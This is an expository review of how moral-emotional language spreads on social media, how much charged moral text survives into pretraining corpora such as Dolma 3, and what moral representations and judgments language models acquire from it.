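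Brady and colleagues also pooled all the available evidence, 27 studies from five laboratories with about 4.8 million messages. In the published article, each additional moral-emotional word was associated with 1.13 times as many shares, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.06 to 1.20. (An earlier abstract gave 1.12.) At 1.13, three such words correspond to about 44% more shares (1.13³ ≈ 1.44). The ends of the interval give 19% and 73%.

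Three moral-emotional words is a lot for one tweet, though. Burton and colleagues report that tweets in the 2017 data contained an average of 0.23 such words. At that average, the pooled ratio implies only about 3% more shares than for a tweet with none. If one post in ten contained three such words and the rest contained none, those posts would receive about 14% of all shares instead of 10%. That is a real shift, but much smaller than the doubling assumed for illustration in the opening section.

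The pooled estimate makes it unlikely that the original result was a fluke of three topics. The association also appeared when Brady and colleagues used the language model GPT-3.5 to measure moral emotion, so it doesn't depend entirely on the word lists. But the association can be positive on average and still be negative on some subjects, such as #MeToo. Pooling also can't resolve the objection about like-minded followers, because every study could share that weakness.

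*Revisiting Moral Contagion Theory in Social Media Data* (Cheng, Rice and colleagues, 2025) reanalysed all nine disputed collections, using the language model GPT-4.1-nano to identify moral content. Moral content predicted more retweets in seven of the nine, with ratios as high as 3.73, which would suggest much larger effects. The size of the ratios means little so far. Cheng, Rice and colleagues describe the work as still in progress, and the dictionary figures they use for comparison appear to mix ratios for moral-emotional words with ratios for distinctly moral ones. GPT-4.1-nano was also barely more accurate than the dictionaries at recognising moral tweets, at 72% against 68–70%. Because the analysis controlled for emotional and moral-emotional words, the result, if it holds, will show that moral talk spreads with or without emotion, which is a different claim from the one about charged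 norms.

The topic may explain some of the disagreement. *The Impact of Blame Attribution on Moral Contagion in Controversial Events* reports that moral-emotional language spread widely on Chinese social media when people blamed an individual, but that the effect weakened or even reversed when they blamed a failure of governance. Ordinary users also gained more from emotional language than verified and institutional accounts did.

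### YouTube, TikTok and Instagram

Most of this research concerns short texts on one platform. In *Moral Outrage Shapes Commitments Beyond Attention*, Park, Bin and colleagues (2026) examined nearly 400,000 news videos that 7 Korean and 16 American YouTube channels posted in 2024. They treated condemnation of other people's morals as outrage, and trained a model to estimate from a video's title and thumbnail how likely the video was to express it.

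In Korea, a video that certainly expressed condemnation would be expected to get 4% more views, 16% more likes and 73% more comments than one that certainly did not. In the United States, it would be expected to get nearly twice the views, more than twice the likes and three times the comments. Praise and sympathy for victims were associated with fewer comments in both countries. These figures compare the two extremes of the scale, so they aren't directly comparable to a ratio per word.

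The analysis controlled for the channel, video length and date, but not the subject. Condemnation was most common in videos about stories such as Donald Trump's hush-money trial and a murder case in Korea, while the Korean videos most neutral in tone were about the weather. Viewers would probably have more to say about a murder than a weather forecast, however the channel worded the title, so some of the apparent effect of outrage may come from the news itself.

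Platforms also differ in which topics draw the most views. *Motivation, Attention, and Visual Platform Design* (Yuan and Chang, 2025) compares about two million TikTok videos with 1.1 million Instagram posts, all posted during the 2024 US presidential campaign. Of the topics studied, the economy was the most common on both platforms. On TikTok, the highest peaks in views per post came from anti-abortion and immigration videos. On Instagram, posts about the economy got the most views and anti-abortion posts the fewest. Yuan and Chang attribute this difference to TikTok recommending videos whether or not the viewer follows the creator, while Instagram favours established accounts.

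Their results don't show that moral language caused the peaks. They compared whole topics instead of testing whether the more moralised posts on a topic got more views, and they counted views, not shares. Instagram captions contained more moral language than TikTok captions. Economic posts on Instagram also used a good deal of the language of loyalty and authority, especially about the regulation of cryptocurrency, so the economy was not a morally neutral topic there.

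### Anger travels better than disgust

Brady and colleagues also ran an exploratory analysis of specific emotions in their 2017 data. Disgust had no significant association with retweeting on any of the three topics. Anger was associated with more retweets on climate change and fewer on same-sex marriage. Only sadness had a consistent result, with fewer retweets on all three topics, by 27% on average.

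One explanation is arousal, meaning how stirred up an emotion makes people. Anger is a high-arousal emotion, while sadness is a low-arousal one. *The MAD Model of Moral Contagion* describes a study of 6,956 news articles in which readers were more likely to email those that provoked awe, anger or anxiety. But disgust is also a high-arousal emotion, so arousal doesn't explain why disgust made no difference on Twitter.

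The absence of an effect is surprising because students were more willing to pass on the urban legends in their most disgusting versions. The two kinds of study may be measuring different things. The story of the rat in the soda bottle can disgust people without using a word for disgust. In an argument about gun control, "disgusting" is often just an insult, and the person using it may be angry rather than nauseated. A search for words on a list would therefore count the insult but miss the rat story. The 2017 topics were also political disputes, in which bodily disgust plays little part except perhaps in some attacks on same-sex marriage.

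Later studies don't show how much disgust contributes, because many of them put anger, contempt and disgust into a single "other-condemning" category. In *Moral Emotions Shape the Virality of COVID-19 Misinformation on Social Media*, Solovev and Pröllochs (2022) used this category to study 10,610 Twitter threads spreading rumours about the pandemic, which users had retweeted more than 24 million times. False rumours spread more widely than true ones when the original tweet contained many other-condemning words. Park and colleagues used the same category for YouTube.

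Hostility to opponents may also account for part of the effect. In *Out-group animosity drives engagement on social media*, Rathje, Van Bavel and van der Linden (2021) tested references to the rival political side alongside moral-emotional words in posts by American politicians and news media. Yuan and Chang report that each reference to the rival side was associated with 67% more sharing in that study. At the pooled ratio of 1.13 per word, four moral-emotional words would give a 63% increase. The comparison is rough because the figures come from different data, but it suggests that mentioning opponents increases sharing more than moral vocabulary does.

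The online evidence thus suggests that norms spread faster when they are expressed with condemnation and, on some subjects, with anger. It gives little support to the idea that disgust by itself has this effect.

### How feedback changes writers and readers

Sharing affects which posts people see, and the response to a post can also affect what its author writes next. Brady, McLoughlin and colleagues found in 2021 that Twitter users who received more likes and shares for expressing outrage were more likely to express it again. Park and colleagues compare the process to reinforcement learning. If someone's mild complaint about a landlord gets two likes and their furious one gets forty, they have a reason to start with fury next time, even if they are no angrier than before. This could affect a body of text more than sharing does, because it encourages people to write new posts rather than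 just repeat existing ones.

Readers then tend to overestimate how angry the writers are. In five studies that Brady and colleagues published in 2023, readers inferred more outrage from tweets than the people who wrote them reported feeling. People shown feeds made up of posts whose outrage readers tended to overestimate thought that the network as a whole was more outraged and its members more politically extreme. They also considered expressions of outrage more socially appropriate. This last effect is the most relevant to norms because it concerns what people believe others will accept. But the norm is about how to talk, so someone can learn that outrage is normal on Twitter without changing their views on an issue such as guns.

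Carriere (2026), in *A comment on "Overperception of moral outrage in online social networks"*, found that a data-processing error had duplicated some observations in three of the 2023 paper's five studies, but all the reported effects remained after he corrected it. He also reanalysed the fifth study with a model that accounts for which tweet each answer was about, and again found the main effects. Because Carriere used the original data, his comment confirms the analysis but can't show whether new participants would respond the same way.

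Popularity can also provoke outrage. PsyPost's *Virality on social media intensifies moral panics according to new study* describes eight studies. Some were experiments in which researchers changed the number of likes and retweets participants saw on a tweet. When a post appeared to have gone viral, people were more likely to see a danger to society and respond with anger. Experiments like these are better evidence of cause and effect than retweet counts, because the researchers controlled what people saw.

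Together, these findings suggest a feedback loop in which outraged posts earn likes, the people who wrote them write more, readers conclude that outrage is widespread, and it comes to seem normal. Each step has some support, but the studies examine the steps separately, so the strength of the whole loop is unknown.

### Sharing a message and adopting a norm

A retweet is weak evidence that anyone has accepted the norm behind a message. Brady, Crockett and Van Bavel give the example of Nancy, who sees and retweets a post that calls a senator from the other party "the worst" and adds a vomiting emoji. By their definition, contagion has occurred even if she feels none of the disgust the emoji expresses. She already disliked the senator's party, so the post may have taught her nothing about right and wrong.

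Both sides of a dispute use moral-emotional language. Among the sample tweets in the 2017 paper, one calls gay marriage an evil lie and another shames the Mormon church for a policy against the children of same-sex parents. If such words help both messages spread, the balance between the opposing norms may not change. And because the messages spread best among people who already agree with them, they may strengthen existing opinions more than they change minds.

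People also share causes they do nothing to support. *Moral outrage spreads petitions online* (Dolan, 2025) reports on an analysis of more than a million posts linking to Change.org petitions. Outrage helped the posts spread but did not always lead people to sign. Signing a petition is free and takes a minute, whereas keeping a norm can mean giving something up for years.

Daniel Effron and William Brady propose that hearing repeatedly about the same wrongdoing dulls people's emotional response, which can make them condemn it less. Their abstract, which Lewis (2025) reproduces in *Normalizing*, also describes a competing cognitive process, so repetition need not soften judgement overall. But if the dulling is strong enough, the violations that spread fastest could come to provoke less of the emotion that helped them spread.

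Fast spread also doesn't imply long survival. Brady and colleagues collected the tweets for their 2017 study over about six weeks, which is too short to show which norms last. Erasmus's rules for boys are nearly five centuries old, so we can see which of them survived.

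## How much charged moral text reaches pretraining corpora

Suppose a diner spits in a shared dish and a disgusted witness posts a furious account of it. However many people share the post, a language model can learn from it in pretraining only if a crawler collects the page and the developers keep it. Developers choose text mainly for its readability, variety and usefulness for skills such as mathematics and programming, so any effect on the amount of charged moral text is mostly unintended.

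*Olmo 3* describes its corpus, Dolma 3, in enough detail to trace the post most of the way into the corpus. The recipe is still current, since *MobileLLM-R2* (2026) also uses Dolma 3's web text for its small on-device models.

### What the crawler collects

Most of Dolma 3 comes from Common Crawl, a nonprofit that has archived billions of web pages since 2008. The archive covers only part of the web and isn't a representative sample. As Baack (2024) explains in *Training Data for the Price of a Sandwich*, the crawler favours domains that many other pages link to, and Facebook and the *New York Times* block it from most or all of their pages. If the witness posts on Facebook, the post probably won't reach the archive. Atari and colleagues found that few Facebook posts have any moral content, so losing Facebook removes some outrage but may not lower the charged share of the archive. Common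 Crawl deliberately keeps hate speech for researchers to study, so an angry tone won't exclude a page at this stage.

When news sites block crawlers, the text that remains available may be slightly more charged. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025), in *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases*, collected the files that set rules for crawlers on each website. Among news outlets, 58% of politically neutral ones blocked OpenAI's crawler, compared with 19.6% of left-leaning and 4.1% of right-leaning ones. Sites with politically mixed audiences also blocked Common Crawl more often than sites with one-sided audiences, though the two groups hardly differed in 2022.

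Bouchaud and Ramaciotti also examined FineWeb, a widely used cleaned version of Common Crawl. Between 2020 and 2025, the share of its text from sites with strongly partisan audiences rose from 27.7% to 31.0%, though these percentages presumably cover only sites with a known audience. The researchers don't claim that blocking caused the rise. Partisan text also isn't necessarily emotionally charged. The word pairs most typical of the left-leaning sites include "climate" with "change", but also "grants" with "NIH", the American medical research agency.

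Blocking AI crawlers takes time to affect a corpus because developers keep using old crawls. Sites began blocking in large numbers only in the second half of 2023, and Dolma 3 draws on 104 crawls up to the end of 2024.

### How deduplication removes popularity

The Olmo team started with 252.6 billion web documents and removed 84.6% of them with simple rules. They dropped spam and adult sites, along with pages that were too short, too long, highly repetitive, or not in English. These rules will probably remove a page with only one angry sentence but can keep a long thread of angry replies. Blocking adult sites may also skew the sexual norms in the data, since it removes pornography but not sermons against it.

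The team then removed repeated text (deduplication) from the remaining 38.7 billion documents, two-thirds of which were exact copies of others. After the team also removed near-copies and long repeated passages, 9.7 billion documents were left.

Deduplication largely removes the effect of sharing on how often a message appears in training data. Suppose 200 of 1,000 posts are charged, and people share each one 1.44 times as often as each uncharged post, which is the pooled estimate for three moral-emotional words. Readers then see charged posts 288 times (200 × 1.44) for every 800 times they see uncharged ones, so charged posts make up 26% of what they see (288 ÷ 1,088). In a deduplicated corpus, each post counts once, so the charged share is 20%.

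Popularity can still affect the corpus through the replies that posts draw. If 200 of 1,000 posts are charged, and each charged post draws 1.44 original replies while each uncharged post draws one, the posts and replies will total 2,088 texts. If every reply matches the tone of its post, 488 of those texts, or 23%, will be charged. If half the replies to charged posts are calm, the charged share falls to 16%. The effect of popularity therefore depends heavily on how people respond, and on whether the rewards for outrage lead them to write more of it.

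Charged moral text can also enter a corpus through quotation. The Olmo team removed repeated passages only if they were at least 500 bytes long, and a tweet of 280 ordinary characters is 280 bytes. If fifty news sites write their own articles about the spitting incident and all quote the same tweet, the tweet can survive in all fifty.

Deduplication also removes many statements of uncharged norms. Employers, tax offices and websites often publish the same rules word for word, whereas people who describe a revolting dinner usually choose their own words. Charged text loses the extra copies created by sharing, but it may become more common relative to official rules that appear in thousands of copies. *MobileLLM-R2* adds a stricter method that compares the meaning of documents and removes those that say nearly the same thing, which could also reduce the amount of formulaic outrage.

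### Toxicity filters and quality filters

Some developers remove toxic text, but this seems to change a corpus much less than filtering for quality. In *What Are They Filtering Out?*, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025) tested seven filters on Common Crawl text that mentions named people. Two word lists and three toxicity classifiers each removed 0.1% to 4.2% of the sentences, depending on the filter and the group of people mentioned. Two quality filters, which keep documents similar to Wikipedia or to pages popular on Reddit, removed 11% to 45%.

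Toxicity is also a poor guide to moral emotion. A list of obscene words will catch a pointless slur but miss moral condemnation such as "he should go to prison for what he did". The main steps that *Olmo 3* describes for web text include the block on adult sites but no toxicity classifier. *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025) supports keeping some toxic text because small models became steadily better at detecting toxicity as researchers added more of it to their training data.

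Quality filters can raise or lower the share of charged moral text in a corpus. In *Organize the Web*, Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025) sorted a corpus of 200 billion tokens by topic and format, and measured how two popular filters changed the mix. The FineWeb-Edu filter selects text for its educational value. The DCLM filter selects text that resembles a set of examples, most of which are conversations with GPT-4.

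| Share of the corpus (%) | Before filtering | FineWeb-Edu filter | DCLM filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Formats* | | | |
| Comment sections | 8.3 | 4.4 | 12.4 |
| Personal blogs | 22.9 | 16.2 | 26.0 |
| News articles | 9.0 | 6.7 | 3.9 |
| Legal notices | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| *Topics* | | | |
| Politics | 7.9 | 8.5 | 12.4 |
| Religion | 4.8 | 8.1 | 5.7 |
| Social life | 4.8 | 1.3 | 4.4 |

The DCLM filter increased the share of comment sections by half, while the educational filter nearly halved it. Both filters cut legal notices, which contain many explicit rules that don't provoke disgust. If comment sections contain more charged norms than average, the share of charged norms should rise under the DCLM filter and probably fall under the educational one.

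Dolma 3's filter is closer to DCLM's and uses some of the same examples. But the Olmo team applied it within each topic and set the balance of topics separately, so the extra political text may not carry over. The team did not control for format, so the extra comment sections might still carry over.

These shares can't show which comments a filter keeps. Wettig and colleagues tried to reproduce each filter's benefits by matching its mix of topics and formats but choosing pages at random within them. This recovered 84% of the educational filter's average benchmark improvement but only 35% of the DCLM filter's. The DCLM filter's benefits evidently depend more on which pages it selects within each topic and format, and it could be selecting the calmer comments.

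The Olmo team then reintroduced some repetition by training on up to seven copies of the pages that their quality classifier ranked highest. In the example they give, they discarded the lowest-ranked 40%. A calm explanation that hardly anyone read may therefore appear in the training data seven times as often as an angry post that thousands of people shared.

### Papers, code and synthetic text

Web pages made up 87% of the text available to the Olmo team but only 76% of the final pretraining mix. Academic papers and other scientific PDFs supplied nearly 14% of the mix, computer code about 7%, and mathematical web pages most of the rest. If none of the other sources contained charged moral text, its share of all tokens would fall by about 13% (0.76 ÷ 0.87 ≈ 0.87). The team also gave far more weight to web pages about science and software, which should lower the share further.

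This dilution affects uncharged norms too. If code replaces a tenth of the web text at random, the corpus loses a tenth of its tax advice along with a tenth of its outrage, and the ratio of charged to uncharged norms stays the same. That ratio falls only if the new material contains uncharged norms, as style guides and research procedures do.

Synthetic text, which other models write or rewrite, probably reduces emotional charge more directly. It makes up about 58% of the 100 billion tokens that Olmo 3 trained on after the main pretraining run. To produce part of this text, the Olmo team had a GPT model turn discussions from academic Reddit forums into multiple-choice questions. A quarrel about research fraud might become a question about the definition of plagiarism.

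The listed sources for Dolma 3's main mix include no separate book collection except Wikibooks. Older corpora relied more on books but were not necessarily more emotionally charged. In *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs*, Trhlik, Caines and Buttery (2026) compared a close copy of the Wikipedia and book corpus used to train BERT, an early language model, with a small corpus considered child-friendly, which includes speech to children, children's books and subtitles. A classifier labelled 0.95% of sentences in the BERT corpus as toxic, and 3.12% of those in the smaller one.

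Whatever developers add, models may still get most of their moral text from the web. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) used a tool to find training documents associated with the answers that OLMo 2, the predecessor of Olmo 3, gave to moral questions in English. More than 90% of those documents came from a web crawl. But web pages also made up most of OLMo 2's training text, so this may only reflect their share of the corpus.

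### What people leave unwritten

The largest distortion may arise before crawlers collect any text, because people write about violations more than compliance. This reporting bias should favour emotionally charged norms, since a revolting violation makes a better story than a form filed late.

But the emotion that makes people report a violation also discourages them from committing it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that people spit in the food at 100 of a million shared meals, and witnesses write about one case in 20, producing five accounts. If 50,000 of a million tax returns are late, and people write about one in 10,000 of those, that also produces five accounts. Disgust makes each violation 500 times more likely to be written about, yet the two norms get equal coverage. Tax offices also publish instructions, so the uncharged norm ends up with more text.

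How much people write about a norm also depends on whether they disagree about it. People on both sides of the abortion debate have a reason to keep writing, while hardly anyone needs to argue against spitting in someone's soup. Reporting bias should therefore favour norms that are both emotionally charged and contested, and may leave out many that are charged but settled. A corpus could contain a lot of moral anger but little text about most of the acts that disgust people.

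In *The Moral Foundations Reddit Corpus* (Trager, Ziabari and colleagues, 2022), trained raters labeled 16,123 Reddit comments. They found no moral content in 34% of the comments from r/AmItheAsshole, where people ask whether they behaved badly, compared with 86% of those from r/nostalgia. The team chose half of the comments for their moral language, so these percentages don't show how common moral content normally is in either forum. But the difference suggests that the moral content of a corpus could also depend heavily on which forums a crawler reaches.

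In *Human language reveals a universal positivity bias* (2015), Dodds and colleagues had native speakers rate how happy or unhappy the most common words in ten languages made them feel. Positive words outnumbered negative ones in every collection of text they examined, including books, news and tweets. This well-known finding seems to be evidence against the idea that emotionally charged norms dominate the moral content that language models absorb.

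The two biases are compatible, because Dodds and colleagues counted distinct words rather than messages. A language can have more positive words, like "friend" and "dinner", than negative words, like "filth", and people can still use the positive words to complain, as in "my friend ruined dinner". Positivity bias is a reason not to assume that a corpus is mostly angry text, but it doesn't show whether most of the norms people mention are emotionally charged.

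### Tools for measuring moral text

Most available tools measure only proxies for charged norms. Word lists take little enough compute to run on trillions of tokens, but the research on Twitter showed that they misclassify insults as disgust.

Trained classifiers take context into account, but they still make errors on the Reddit corpus. Trager and colleagues report F1 scores, which combine precision (the share of flagged texts that belong to a category) with recall (the share of a category's texts that the classifier finds). A perfect classifier scores 1. The best version of BERT scored 0.62 for care and 0.51 for purity. Two eight-billion-parameter models, given only instructions, scored at most 0.17 for purity. Today's much larger models may well do better.

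Classifiers also make more mistakes on text from a new source. When the team trained BERT on Reddit comments and tested it on tweets, precision for purity was 0.56 and recall was 0.18, so the classifier missed more than four in five purity tweets. If purity appeared in 2% of texts and these figures held, the classifier would flag about 0.64% of them (2% × 0.18 ÷ 0.56), less than a third of the true rate. For care, with a precision of 0.58 and a recall of 0.48, the estimate would be 83% of the true rate. An audit using this classifier would therefore underestimate how common purity is relative to care by more than half.

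The human labels also have limits. Five undergraduates at one American university did most of the labelling, and they were more liberal and from richer families than the average American. The labels were also for moral foundations, which are only a rough proxy for emotional charge. Purity was the rarest foundation, appearing in 2% of the comments.

*Historical reconstruction of human moralization with word association and text corpora*, by Ramezani, Stellar and colleagues, presents HistMoral, a program that measures which concepts people connect with morality. It builds on experiments in which people list the words that another word brings to mind. "Smoking", for instance, brings up "bad" and "addiction". A concept's moral relevance is roughly the proportion of moral terms among its associations. Nobody ran such experiments in the 1850s, so a neural network estimates the associations from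 how writers of each decade used the word.

For recent decades, HistMoral's estimates correlate at 0.67 with the results of real association experiments, so they account for about 45% of the variation between concepts. Names of diseases scored much higher for moral relevance than either random words or words that were about equally unpleasant. Disease typically causes disgust, so this could reflect a link between disgust and morality, or the fact that people blame the sick for how they live. Across 20,788 concepts, the more morally relevant ones were only slightly more negative, with a correlation of −0.14.

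HistMoral scores concepts, not norms. A high score for "cholera" doesn't identify any rule about cholera or show how much text mentions one. Set phrases can also distort the scores. The score for "axis" peaks in the 1940s because of the Axis powers and again in the 2000s, perhaps because George W. Bush spoke of an "axis of evil". Ramezani and colleagues worked with historical American texts and the *New York Times*, so they would have to check the method on web text before using it to audit a corpus such as Dolma 3.

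### Collections of written norms

The best-known dataset that states norms outright is Social Chemistry 101, which Maxwell Forbes and colleagues published in 2020. They collected about 104,000 short descriptions of everyday situations and paid people to write rules that applied to those situations, such as "it's rude to run a blender early in the morning". The dataset contains about 292,000 rules, with labels for the moral foundations involved and for how many people would probably agree.

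A dataset of moral rules like Social Chemistry 101 has little direct effect on pretraining because it is tiny. At 15 tokens a rule, the whole dataset would make up less than a millionth of Olmo 3's pretraining text. It could be more useful for auditing a corpus, since researchers could search the text for each rule.

The norm dataset would be a misleading baseline because its situations already come from writing. Many are from r/AmItheAsshole and a Reddit forum for confessions, and others are from the advice column Dear Abby and a collection of short stories. People write to the forums and the column about quarrels and guilt. In Trager and colleagues' sample, 26% of the comments from r/AmItheAsshole concerned care and under 3% concerned purity. An audit that compared a web corpus with norms drawn from Reddit might find no imbalance because both were skewed in the same way.

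### An audit nobody seems to have done

Nobody seems to have published an audit that sorts the norms in a modern pretraining corpus by their emotional backing. Counts of toxic sentences, like those of Trhlik and colleagues, are probably the nearest substitute, though toxicity differs from emotional backing. An audit looks feasible because Common Crawl is public and the Olmo team has released its training mix.

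Researchers would need a list of norms that doesn't come from the web. They could ask a representative sample of people which rules they hold, and prompt some of them at random moments to name a rule they have just followed or seen someone break. The survey would give a baseline for the norms people hold, and the prompts would give one for the norms that come up in daily life. The prompts matter because people listing rules from memory may think of the dramatic ones first.

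A separate group would rate each forbidden act for disgust and anger. To keep the emotion distinct from the rule, the raters could imagine a country where the act is allowed and everyone does it. As with Erasmus's rules, ratings from people who never lived under the rule would be even better.

The researchers would then sample passages from the raw crawl, the deduplicated text, and the final mix. A language model would identify any norm in each passage and label whether the writer stated it, described a violation of it, or argued against it. People would check enough of the labels to estimate precision and recall separately for charged and uncharged norms, so the researchers could correct for errors like the one with purity.

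The main result would be a ratio for each stage:

over-representation = charged share of the norms mentioned in the text ÷ charged share of the norms in the baseline

If 30% of the norm mentions in a corpus concern charged norms and 20% of the norms people hold are charged, the ratio of the two shares is 1.5. Estimating a share of about 20% to within two percentage points takes about 1,500 mentions of norms. If one passage in twenty mentions a norm, finding that many takes about 31,000 passages for each stage, which a language model could label quickly.

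Comparing the ratio at each stage would help locate the cause of the imbalance. A ratio of 1.5 in both the raw crawl and the final mix would suggest that the imbalance comes from what people write and which sites the crawler reaches. If the ratio rose only after quality filtering, the developers could correct it by changing their classifier.

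## What moral content a pretrained model takes from text

Suppose an audit found that charged norms make up 30% of the norm mentions in a pretraining corpus. The mathematics of pretraining gives a reason to expect that a model trained on that corpus would reproduce this share fairly closely, though it might exaggerate or reduce it.

### Why predictions follow frequencies

At each position in a text, the model gives every possible next token a probability. Training reduces the cross-entropy loss, which measures how badly those probabilities fit the text:

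loss = −(1/*N*) Σ log *q*(*x*<sub>t</sub> | *x*<sub>1</sub>, …, *x*<sub>t−1</sub>)

Here *N* is the number of tokens, *x*<sub>t</sub> is the token at position *t*, and *q* is the probability the model gave that token, given the tokens before it. The loss is low if the model gave high probabilities to the tokens that came next.

Suppose the corpus contains 1,000 passages with the words "Spitting in a shared dish is", and that 700 continue with "disgusting" and 300 with "rude". For simplicity, treat each word as one token. If the model gives "disgusting" a probability of *q* and "rude" a probability of 1 − *q*, its average loss on that word is:

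−0.7 log *q* − 0.3 log(1 − *q*)

If a model gives "disgusting" a probability of *q*, its average loss is lowest where 0.7/*q* = 0.3/(1 − *q*), which gives *q* = 0.7. With natural logarithms, the loss there is 0.61. It rises to 0.69 at *q* = 0.5, 0.76 at *q* = 0.9, and 1.39 at *q* = 0.99. A model that exaggerated the disgust would predict the text less well, and further training would bring the probability back down.

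A million passages about spitting with the same split would also lead to a probability of 0.7. The extra text would make the estimate more reliable, and the model would mention spitting more often when generating text freely, but its verdict would be no harsher. The claim that models learn norms in proportion to exposure is therefore only partly right. A dull norm such as the tax deadline needs only enough text for the model to learn it well, and tax offices publish more than enough.

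A model's predictions never perfectly match the frequencies in its training text. The model uses the same parameters for every subject, so a large amount of angry text on one topic can affect its predictions on another, especially where it has seen few examples. The frequencies in the training text can also differ from those in the source material if developers repeated some pages several times.

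The way people run a model can also distort its output. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the model favours likely tokens. If a model gives "disgusting" a probability of 70% and one other word 30%, it writes "disgusting" 70% of the time at a temperature of 1. At 0.5, the probabilities are squared and rescaled, which raises the figure to 84% (0.49 ÷ 0.58). If the model always picks the most likely token, it writes "disgusting" every time. Lower temperatures exaggerate whatever is already most common, including calm remarks about tax.

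### Learning who says what

The 70% in the example is an average over different kinds of writing. Suppose 800 of the passages come from forum threads, where 85% of writers choose "disgusting", and 200 come from etiquette guides, where 10% do. The overall share is 70%. A model that gives "disgusting" a probability of 0.7 everywhere has a loss of 0.61, but one that gives it 0.85 in forum threads and 0.1 in guides has a loss of 0.40. Training therefore favours a model that can tell the two kinds of writing apart.

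A norm can thus be very common in the corpus without the model applying it by default, because the model may have learned it as something that angry commenters write. If a corpus contains both sermons against gay marriage and speeches in favour of it, the model learns to continue each with the same position it already takes.

In 2022, Gabriel Simmons found that models tailored their moral justifications to the political identity in the prompt, which he called "moral mimicry". Zangari and colleagues report that larger models are generally better at it. There is reason to expect this mimicry, because models are trained to predict text, and telling speakers apart is part of doing that well.

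A base model's answer to a moral question depends on what kind of document the question seems to come from. Post-training makes the model far more likely to write like some kinds of documents than others, so it could change how much emotionally charged norms influence the model's answers without teaching it any new norms.

### A direction for right and wrong

A model could learn who says what and still have some general representation of right and wrong. Researchers began looking for such a representation in embeddings, the numerical codes that language models assign to sentences. *The Moral Choice Machine* (2020) put verbs for approved and disapproved actions into simple questions and used the embeddings to score each verb. The 50 approved verbs averaged −0.007, and the 50 disapproved verbs averaged −0.369.

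In 2022, Patrick Schramowski and colleagues refined this into a "moral direction". They put verbs with good and bad connotations into ten questions, such as "Should I [verb]?", and averaged the embeddings for each verb. They then used principal component analysis to find the direction along which these averages varied most. Because only the verbs differed, this direction should mainly reflect whether an action is good or bad. A new sentence's position along it gives the sentence's score, from about −1 for very bad to 1 for very good.

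Hämmerl, Deiseroth and colleagues (2023), in *Speaking Multiple Languages Affects the Moral Bias of Language Models*, applied the method to Arabic, Chinese, Czech, English and German. The correlation between a multilingual model's scores and people's ratings ranged from 0.74 to 0.86 across the languages. But the researchers had first trained the model further to judge how pairs of sentences relate to each other. When they averaged the original model's token embeddings instead, the correlations were between −0.30 and 0.10. The extra training was not about morality, so it may only have made existing information easier to extract, but the higher correlations can't be attributed to pretraining alone.

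The method also relied heavily on individual words. "Traitors ... like you!" got a positive score in English, probably because of "like you". The multilingual model gave "Pures Gift", German for "pure poison", a score of 0.65, perhaps because it treated "Gift" as the English word. It also had trouble with negation.

These studies support the idea that models learn a rough distinction between good and bad from text, but a single scale can't show whether disgust has too much influence, because a revolting act and a cruel one could both score −0.8 for different reasons.

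### Purity inside the model

*Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (Yu, Yi and colleagues, 2026) looks for each of the five moral foundations separately in seven base models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families and in the instruction-tuned version of each. Because the study includes base models, its results can show which foundations were present before post-training.

The researchers assembled about 200 one-sentence scenarios for each moral foundation, most of them written by a GPT model and checked by people, and about 200 more in which someone only breaks a convention. They recorded a model's activations, the numbers it computes at each layer, as it read each scenario. For each foundation, they then subtracted the average activations for the convention-breaking scenarios from the average for that foundation's scenarios. For purity, this gives a direction that points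 from oddity towards impurity.

To test these directions on ordinary writing, the team scored the Reddit comments that Trager and colleagues had labelled for moral foundations. They measured how far the scores for each foundation lay from those for the conventional comparison texts, in units of the spread within the groups. All five foundations differed from the comparison texts in all seven base models, by 0.16 to 0.71. The largest difference was for purity in a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model, and even there the scores overlapped a lot. If they followed a bell curve, a random purity comment would outscore a random comparison text about 69% of the time, against 50% by chance.

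Across the base models, authority had the highest median distance (0.39) and loyalty the lowest (0.24). If models learned disgust-backed content best, we might expect purity to have the highest. Post-training had no consistent effect. It increased the distance for purity by 0.25 in the Mistral model but reduced the distances for all five foundations in the smallest Qwen model.

Purity did stand out in another way, as its direction was unusually distinct from those of the other foundations in 12 of the 14 models. In one instruction-tuned Llama model, the distance between purity and authority was 0.82, compared with 0.07 between loyalty and authority. Moral foundations theory usually groups all three together as "binding" concerns, so the models don't reproduce that grouping.

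A representation can be distinct without being influential. Purity may be easy to separate because people discuss it in unusual vocabulary, such as words for bodies, disease and religion. Negative tone is a less likely explanation, since the purity scenarios scored almost as neutral as the conventional ones on an automatic measure of tone.

Yu and colleagues also used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activations into thousands of narrower features. The features they linked to purity included one for health and immunity and another for the religious education of Christian children. Neither necessarily involves disgust, so the purity direction, like a count of purity language, is an imperfect proxy for emotional charge.

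Yu and colleagues tested whether the directions affect answers by adding them to a model's activations while it filled in a moral questionnaire. In 68 of 70 combinations of model and foundation, the score for that foundation rose or fell roughly in line with how much they added. In the instruction-tuned Llama model with eight billion parameters, the purity direction had nearly as strong an effect as the fairness direction, and more than four times as strong an effect as the authority direction. Purity can therefore influence the model's answers, but the experiment doesn't show how much it contributes when no direction is added.

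### How chat models' moral judgments compare with people's

Asking models how wrong various acts are gives more direct evidence of how much weight they give different moral norms. In *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, Kirgis (2025) gave 21 models from six companies 116 short scenarios that a representative sample of Americans had already rated. In a purity scenario, a man has sex with a frozen chicken before cooking it for dinner. In a loyalty scenario, an employee jokes with competitors about how badly his company did last year. The models rated each act from 0, "not at all wrong", to 4, "extremely wrong".

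On average, the models rated violations of care, fairness and liberty as more wrong than people did, and violations of loyalty, authority and purity as less wrong. The gap was largest for loyalty. At nearly every company, the larger and more capable models were further from the American average. They gave less weight to loyalty and authority and more to care, fairness and liberty.

The low weight on purity is evidence against the claim that norms backed by disgust dominate these models' judgments. It is weaker evidence about outrage, because anger often backs norms of care and fairness. In one care scenario, for example, a teenage boy chuckles at an amputee on the subway, which would make most people angry. A model that is stricter than people about cruelty and more relaxed about defilement could therefore still give too much weight to emotionally charged norms.

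The human ratings date from 2015 or earlier, and purity arguments have been losing public support for decades, so some of the gap may reflect changes in Americans' views since then. Kirgis also cautions that more human samples are needed. The newest models he tested, such as GPT-4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, are now well behind the best available, so the trend with capability may not have continued in later models.

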